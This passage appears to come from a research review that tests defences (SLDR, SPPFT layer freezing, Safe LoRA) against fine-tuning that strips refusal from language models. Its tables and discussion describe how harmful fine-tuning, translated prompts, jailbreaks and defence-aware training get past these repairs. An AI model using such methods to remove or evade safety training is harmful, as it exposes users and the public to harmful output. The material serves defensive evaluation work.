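| Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 (average) | 11.54% → 0.08% | 92.39% → 92.32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AG News | 14.3% → 0.1% | 83.0% → 83.0% |
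| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 12.3% → 0.0% | 72.1% → 72.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 5.4% → 0.2% | 92.8% → 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SST-2 | 3.2% → 0.2% | 94.6% → 94.6% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2, SST-2 | 49.4% → 0.1% | 95.2% → 95.1% |

These are the strongest results of any repair here, and they were stable across four random seeds. On three other collections of harmful requests, between 1.0% and 1.8% of answers were harmful.

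Task accuracy stays high because of the switch, rather than because the repair is limited to two layers. Accuracy on AG News was 84.3% when the switch controlled the repair and 72.7% when the repair was always on, so retraining just two layers can evidently disrupt a task a great deal.

SLDR therefore depends on the switch detecting harmful requests. This is reasonable, since the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts still differ after fine-tuning. But these tasks are easy for the switch, because movie reviews, news articles and mathematics problems look nothing like harmful requests. Harmless questions that sound dangerous should be harder, because their hidden states resemble those of malicious requests. The switch might send them to the repaired layers, which have learned only to give safe answers to harmful requests, and the model might then refuse too often.

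SLDR has a clearer weakness against disguised requests. When harmful requests were translated into Zulu, 66.8% of answers were harmful without SLDR and 61.5% with it. For jailbreak prompts collected from social media, the harmful share fell only from 18.2% to 15.5%.

### Does the choice of layers explain the gains?

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues describe both selected layers as essential. They tested this by retraining different layers in two models fine-tuned on SST-2. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

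| Layers retrained | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B-v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.20% | 49.40% |
| Lowest-scoring layer | 0.80% | 0.00% |
| Highest-scoring layer | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Both | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Other layers, without these two | 0.90% | 0.20% |

In each model, one layer alone did as well as the pair or better. Retraining the other layers worked almost as well in Mistral. The scores are all multiples of 0.1%, which suggests 1,000 test requests, so 0.20% and 0.10% would mean two harmful answers and one. In Qwen2.5 the corresponding numbers are nine and two. That is stronger evidence of a difference, but if both versions were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time. Most of the improvement in both models seems to come from training on safe answers rather than from the choice of layers. Retraining two randomly chosen layers would be a better control,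 since the last row probably involves retraining far more than two.

Experiments by Ao and colleagues support a similar conclusion about Safe LoRA. Its cosine test mostly selected updates near the beginning and end of Llama-2, whereas their distance measure selected updates throughout the network. Replacing the selected updates with projected versions reduced attack success from 25.3% to 8.6% with the cosine test and 6.7% with the distance measure, so quite different selections had similar benefits. Neither selection resembles the band of layers 6–14 that SPPFT freezes in this model.

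The selection rule mattered much more in Djuhera and colleagues' experiment. Selecting updates by Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity raised Llama-3.1's rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests from 8.8% to 17.4% and lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 78.5% to 42.1%. They argue that a distance test flags large changes even when they are safe. This seems to contradict Ao and colleagues, whose distance-based selection slightly outperformed the cosine test. But 42.1% is also far below the 73.8% that Llama-3.1 scored before any fine-tuning, so merging must have damaged the model and not merely undone what it had learned. The experiment therefore shows that some selections are harmful, but not that the cosine test finds the layers responsible for refusal.

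The best evidence that location matters comes from Yi and colleagues, who ran a control with randomly selected entries. On SST-2, patching random entries lowered the share of harmful answers from 56.6% to 46.1%, while patching the entries chosen for safety lowered it to 20.4%. Two older methods of choosing entries lowered it to 31.4% and 30.1%. Random patching achieved a little under a third of the full improvement, and the rest depended on choosing the right entries.

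They also patched different groups of layers in Llama-3-8B. Patching layers 8–11 reduced harmful answers most, which agrees well with the weight transplants by Zong and colleagues, but it also substantially reduced accuracy on AG News. The layers most useful for restoring refusal in this model were therefore also important for the new task, which is a problem for any method meant to restore refusal without reducing accuracy on the task.

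None of these controls tests shrinking the whole fine-tuning update uniformly. Lee and colleagues compared shrinking the update with a projection in the style of Safe LoRA, which uses the directions that alignment changed, and matched the amount of shrinking to the projection. The projection restored more refusal than shrinking after ordinary harmful fine-tuning, but no more when whoever fine-tuned the model had prepared for the repair.

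## Does freezing still protect when the training data are harmful?

Most of the evidence for freezing comes from fine-tuning on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with compliant answers is a harder test, because it teaches the unfrozen layers to comply. Lee and colleagues ran this test in October 2026 on six aligned models from four families: Llama-3.1-8B and Tulu-3-8B, which share a base model; OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-2-13B; Qwen2.5-14B; and Yi-1.5-9B.

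They trained each model on between 5 and 100 harmful examples, with three random seeds for each amount, and used activation patching to find the depth at which refusal could be restored. They then returned to the aligned model, froze every layer from the input up to that depth, and repeated the training. This directly tests whether successfully restoring refusal identifies layers worth protecting.

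### The depth at which refusal returns

The experimenters copied the aligned model's hidden states into the damaged model, one layer at a time, and repeated the patch for every token of the answer. If they had patched only the prompt, the damaged lower layers would have controlled the output again once the answer began.

Refusal returned abruptly as the patch moved to later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, patching layer 12 (counting from 0) gave 0–5% refusal, layer 15 gave 77–91%, and layer 18 gave 90–93%, compared with 92–96% in the original model. All ranges from this study are across seeds. The *transition depth* is the shallowest tested layer where a patch restores at least half the refusal that a patch at the last layer restores. It was layer 15 for every seed, and changing the threshold to a quarter or three quarters gave the same layer.

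A patch replaces a lot of information at once, so it might cause refusals simply by disrupting the model. To check this, Lee and colleagues patched in the aligned model's states from a different prompt. The refusal rate never exceeded 10% when that prompt was harmless, but when it was harmful, the rate was about 50% at layers 18 and 23 and over 90% at layer 27. By layer 27 the state seems to carry a general tendency to refuse, whereas in the middle layers its effect still depends partly on the particular request.

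In all six models, the transition was deeper after 100 examples than after the smallest number that reliably removed refusal. In a separate set of Llama runs, the average transition was at layer 12 after five examples and layer 17 after 100. The six models come from only four independent families, so chance alone would produce a result this consistent one time in sixteen.

Harmful and harmless prompts remained distinguishable after harmful training, which extends what Cao and colleagues found for harmless fine-tuning. Probes fitted on the aligned models and applied unchanged to the damaged ones had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.995. But at the probes' original cut-off, accuracy was 60% or less in 49 of 72 measurements (guessing would give 50%). Training had shifted the scores of all prompts together, which preserved their ranking but left the cut-off in the wrong place. On new prompts in Llama,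 resetting the cut-off with harmless prompts alone raised accuracy from 60% to 71%. That might help a provider flag harmful requests, but it doesn't make the model refuse them.

### Small amounts of harmful data

The table shows the share of AdvBench requests refused after training on a small number of harmful examples. The matched control freezes the same number of layers, counted from the output end of the network instead of the input end.

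| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Layers up to the transition frozen | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

The result is clearest for Llama. Freezing the last 18 of its 32 layers preserved some refusal, as the toy example of freezing would predict, because training had fewer weights to change. Freezing the first 18 preserved nearly all of it, so most of the protection in this model came from the position of the frozen layers.

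OLMo-2-7B was similar. In Tulu, freezing the lower layers clearly worked better than the control, but the model still lost about half its refusals or more. Tulu has the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B and, if anything, refused slightly more before the training, so neither architecture nor initial refusal rate explains why it was harder to protect at 25 examples. The different amounts of harmful data might explain it, since Llama's protection had also collapsed by 25 examples.

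The results for Qwen and Yi are weaker evidence about whether the position of the frozen layers matters. In both models, the frozen band covers more than half of the 48 layers, so a control of the same size at the other end has to include some of the same layers. The two versions share 32 of their 40 frozen layers in Yi and 16 of their 32 in Qwen. With this much overlap, one would expect similar results. A control with less overlap would need a smaller frozen band.

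The table omits OLMo-2-13B because training on five or ten examples did not reliably remove its refusal even with nothing frozen, so any method would have appeared to protect it.

### Larger amounts, and harmful examples within a task

Freezing the lower layers no longer protected the models when they were fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. With those layers frozen, all six models refused 0–3% of requests after training, compared with 91–100% before. The matched controls refused 0–7%. Full fine-tuning of Llama gave the same result as LoRA.

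Freezing still protected Llama at ten examples, but the protection had collapsed at 25. More examples also mean more training steps, so these runs alone don't show whether the harmful content or the length of training ended the protection. Lee and colleagues also trained Llama on 100 examples in total and varied only how many were harmful, which helps separate the two explanations.

| Harmful share | Nothing frozen | Layers 0–17 frozen | Matched control |
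|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

The number of examples was the same in every row, so the harmful content must account for the drop from the first row to the second. Training on five harmful and 95 harmless examples did only slightly more damage than training on the five harmful ones alone.

The 5% in the first row is five examples, whereas 5% of a customer's 10,000-example dataset would be 500. If the number of harmful examples matters more than their share, freezing would fail on the larger dataset, so the first row doesn't show that freezing tolerates 5% contamination in general. Nobody has varied number and share independently, and a provider would need to know which matters before relying on this result.

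The model still learned its task with layers 0–17 frozen. Lee and colleagues measured learning by negative log-likelihood on held-out answers, which falls as the model assigns higher probability to the correct answers. It fell from 1.94 to 1.44–1.53 with nothing frozen and to 1.52–1.56 with those layers frozen, so the frozen model made nearly nine tenths of the improvement. The frozen models were scored only on likelihood, however, which may overstate how much they learned. In a related experiment, where the researchers removed part of the update after training, the models kept 98% of the gain in likelihood but only 28% of the gain in how closely their written answers matched the reference answers.

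### Why healthy lower layers were not enough

Because the frozen layers start at the input, a Llama model with layers 0–17 frozen computes exactly the same hidden states up to layer 17 as the aligned model does for the same text. In the unrestricted run, supplying the aligned model's states at layer 15 was enough to restore most refusals. The frozen model complies with harmful requests even though it already computes those states.

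The upper layers account for the difference. Unrestricted training changed them too, but the model still refused when they received a healthy state from the lower layers. With the lower layers frozen, training had to make the model comply by changing the upper layers alone, and it succeeded. Under full fine-tuning, the unfrozen weight matrices moved 9–25% further on average than in the unrestricted run.

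Lee and colleagues call this relocation, and patching the newly trained models shows where the damage went.

| Model | Transition with nothing frozen | Frozen layers | Transition after freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 0–17 | 27–28 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 15 | 0–15 | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15–18 | 0–16 | 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 19 | 0–20 | 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31 | 0–31 | 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 36–40 | 0–39 | 43 |

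Part of this pattern is guaranteed. Patching a frozen layer replaces a state with an identical one, so if refusal is lost, the transition must be above the frozen layers. In Tulu, the lowest possible transition was at 16, and the observed one was at 17. In OLMo-2-7B and Yi, some of the unrestricted runs already had their transition just above the boundary, so the frozen layers did not cover all of the original damage.

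Llama's transition shifts much further than the experimental setup requires. Patching layers 18, 21 and 24 restored almost no refusal, which returned only ten or more layers above the boundary. The transition doesn't simply follow the boundary upward, because freezing a smaller group, layers 0–5, left it at layer 15 for every seed. It moved far only when the frozen layers included its earlier position.

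A test in the opposite direction supports the Llama result. The researchers copied hidden states from the model trained with frozen layers into the aligned model. Copying at layers 28, 30 and 31 reduced refusal from 93–95% to zero. Copying states from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left refusal at 70–85%, so disruption from copying explains only a small part of the effect.

For these six models and this kind of data, the results refute the third premise of the case for layer protection, that leaving the band unchanged is enough to keep refusal. They are compatible with the second premise, that fine-tuning weakens refusal by changing the band, because when no layers were frozen, the damage that patching had to repair was in the lower layers. But training could also make the model comply in other ways.

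Models seem to differ in how many ways harmful training can get around frozen layers. With nearly the whole network frozen, OLMo-2-13B still refused 90–96% of requests after 100 harmful examples and OLMo-2-7B refused 66–73%, while the other four models got no comparable protection. The reason is unknown. In OLMo-2-13B, the healthy state's effect on refusal came almost entirely from a single direction, whereas in Llama and Yi one direction reproduced at most 39% of it. A simpler refusal mechanism may leave training fewer ways around it, but the evidence for this comes from only one model.

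The range of data is also narrow. All the harmful examples came from one collection, and no run used more than 100 of them. Llama was the only model in which the researchers tracked how the transition moved across a series of freezing boundaries.

### SPPFT's published bands

The frozen groups above are much larger than the ones SPPFT uses, and they start at the input. To test SPPFT more directly, Lee and colleagues froze its published bands during full fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. For each control, they froze an equally wide band of higher layers.

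| Model | Frozen band | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, band frozen | Refusal, matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| Gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 11–15 | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

Before training, all four models refused at least 93% of the requests. Freezing the published bands therefore did not preserve refusal, and no band clearly outperformed its control. Gemma did slightly better than the other models, but its control did even better for one of the three seeds.

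This is good evidence that the bands don't withstand 100 harmful examples, but weak evidence that their position doesn't matter, because a difference can hardly show when refusal is close to zero in every run. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the lower layers looked no better than the control at 100 examples but far better at five. The published bands have not been tested this way with fewer than 100 examples.

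### Complying without causing harm

The results so far measure explicit refusal. Freezing looks better when Llama Guard 3 judges the replies. The table shows the main experiment with 100 harmful examples again, and its last two columns count replies that Llama Guard 3 labeled safe even though they contained no recognizable refusal.

| Model | Rated unsafe, nothing frozen | Rated unsafe, lower layers frozen | Rated unsafe, matched control | Safe non-refusals of 300, nothing frozen | Safe non-refusals of 300, lower layers frozen |
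|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% | 12 | 27 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% | 18 | 96 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% | 33 | 114 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% | 24 | 161 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% | 14 | 74 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% | 30 | 63 |

Freezing lowered the unsafe rate in every model, while the controls barely lowered it except in Qwen. OLMo-2-13B had almost stopped refusing in the usual words, but more than half of its replies were safe without being refusals. Across the six models, two thirds of the safe non-refusals included a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked to teach people to bully others online, a frozen Llama model repeated the request as a question and then recommended being respectful and kind.

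These replies shouldn't count as failures of freezing, since they give the user nothing harmful. A possible explanation is that the lower layers still mark the request as harmful, but the retrained upper layers no longer begin with a refusal. This explanation is untested, though it would predict the position effect.

Freezing reduced the harm after 100 examples, but the models with frozen layers still had unsafe rates far above the aligned models' 0–9%. Llama, which has the strongest evidence of protection at five examples, benefited least from freezing at 100.

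### When a low harm score reflects lost ability

A model can also get a low harm score because it can no longer write any useful answer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that safety measurements on fine-tuned models mean little without measurements of capability. After each pass through the training data, they recorded the model's replies to 1,840 unsafe questions and its accuracy on its task. They also computed the *perplexity* of the replies under GPT-2, an older language model. Perplexity is high when a model predicts a text poorly, so high perplexity is a rough sign of incoherence.

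In their experiments, losing ability made models look more harmful, as with the one-letter replies that Llama Guard labeled unsafe. In that Qwen model, the average harm score rose with perplexity. Other scorers could make the opposite mistake. A scorer based on usable harmful details would find none in a single letter and would rate the model safe. The direction of the error depends on how a scorer treats text that answers nothing, so a low harm score needs to be checked against whether the replies make sense and whether the model can still do its task.

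The safe replies under freezing pass the first check, since only one of the 535 was degenerate and their median length was 55 words. The frozen models also learned the training data. Under full fine-tuning, Llama fitted the harmful examples equally well with and without its lower layers frozen (a training loss of 0.14–0.16 against 0.13–0.17), yet the share of unsafe replies was 67–85% with the freeze and 96–98% without it. The matched control fitted the examples much worse, with a loss of 0.39–0.42, but its replies were just as unsafe as those of the unrestricted model. Training loss on the harmful data is evidently a poor guide to how harmful a model became.

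Perplexity can miss repetitive output, because text that repeats one sentence endlessly is very predictable. Lee and colleagues therefore also measured how varied the wording was, and accounting for this changed the refusal rates in the freezing experiment by at most 3 points. The problem was more serious in the tests of the safety-direction penalty by Zhu and colleagues, where most of the smaller model's apparent refusals were repetitive loops.

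Measured safety also depends on when training stops. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harm scores generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then fell, while task accuracy was usually highest at the end. A researcher who stopped early would therefore report a less safe model than the one a user would deploy. To avoid this, Vishnubhotla and colleagues choose the stopping point by task performance, which would also make comparisons between frozen and unrestricted models fairer. Llama with layers 0–17 frozen had learned its task slightly less well than the unrestricted model, and an unrestricted model stopped at the same level of performance might also have kept some refusals. The matched control doesn't rule this out because it learned the task better than either model.

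### Why SPPFT's own test came out better

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports that SPPFT kept the harmful rate of Llama-2 and Phi-3 well below that of full fine-tuning, even with 50 to 200 malicious examples among 1,000 ordinary ones. In the mixed-data experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, 15 harmful examples ended most refusals, even though the frozen group was two to four times as large as the SPPFT bands. Both tests used harmful data, so its presence alone does not explain the difference.

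The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. SPPFT's advantage is relative to full fine-tuning, whereas the later study compares refusal with the original model's. Freezing also beat full fine-tuning in the later study. At 15% harmful data, Llama Guard rated 42–66% of the frozen model's replies unsafe, compared with 82–98% with nothing frozen.

Different scoring can't fully explain the conflicting results. Lee and colleagues froze SPPFT's own bands, trained on harmful examples alone, and scored the outputs with Llama Guard. They found little benefit in the two models from the original test. In Llama-2, the unsafe rate was 81–90% with the band frozen and 63–97% with nothing frozen. In Phi-3, it was 78–97% with the band frozen and 86–96% with nothing frozen.

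The ordinary examples could explain the studies' different results. A thousand of them may keep the model close to its usual behavior, while training on 100 harmful examples alone pushes it only toward harmful behavior. Ordinary data did not protect Llama-3.1-8B when 15% of the examples were harmful, but that is a different model and there were only 85 ordinary examples. The studies also differed in the content of the malicious examples and the strength of the training. Since freezing often only delays the loss of refusal, gentler training could end before refusal is lost. This seems the most likely explanation, though no experiment has isolated it. Repeating the original mixtures on Llama-2 and Phi-3 with matched controls, both kinds of score and longer training would test it.

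SPPFT's assumption that users don't know which layers are frozen explains little of the difference. Lee and colleagues describe an attacker who does know, but in their freezing experiments they simply rerun the training on the unfrozen parameters.

The assumption that the provider filters the data matters more. Good filtering leaves perhaps a handful of harmful examples, and freezing limited the damage best when there were that few, so the two measures complement each other. The evidence for combining them comes from experiments that froze more than half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. It is unknown whether freezing SPPFT's much smaller bands of layers would protect as well.

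### What a fair test needs

Lee and colleagues propose five checks for any defense that depends on locating refusal. Their exclusions and the work on capability suggest further checks.

1. The aligned model must refuse reliably at the start, and unprotected training must remove that refusal. Mistral-7B-v0.3 refused only 16–18% of AdvBench requests before any training, so the researchers left it out.
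2. A matched control should apply an equally strong intervention elsewhere. For freezing, this means equally many layers with as little overlap as possible. For a repair that shrinks the fine-tuning update, it means shrinking the update by the same amount without choosing a direction.
3. The test should cover several amounts of harmful data and report where protection ends. The Llama freeze would look excellent in a study that stopped at five examples and useless in one that started at 100. The number of harmful examples and their share of the data should vary separately.
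4. The training should also vary, and at least one version should take the defense into account. In a second study of repairs, removing the two strongest components of each LoRA update brought refusal back to 76–100% in four models. In Llama, ordinary changes to the training reduced the repaired model's refusal to about a third of its original level, and an attacker who knew about the repair defeated it completely.
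5. Refusal, harmfulness, coherence and task performance should all come from the same version of the model, along with its behavior on harmless requests. One attempt to restore refusal in Qwen2.5-14B, by adding a refusal direction back into its hidden states, reached 98% on harmful requests. The model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless ones.
6. The provider needs some way to notice that the protection has failed. Lee and colleagues built a detector that looks for unusual LoRA updates and set it to raise false alarms on at most 5% of harmless fine-tunes. It caught three of the 14 cases in which their repair failed on Llama. Ten of the 11 it missed came from ordinary harmful training, whose updates looked no different from those of harmless fine-tunes.
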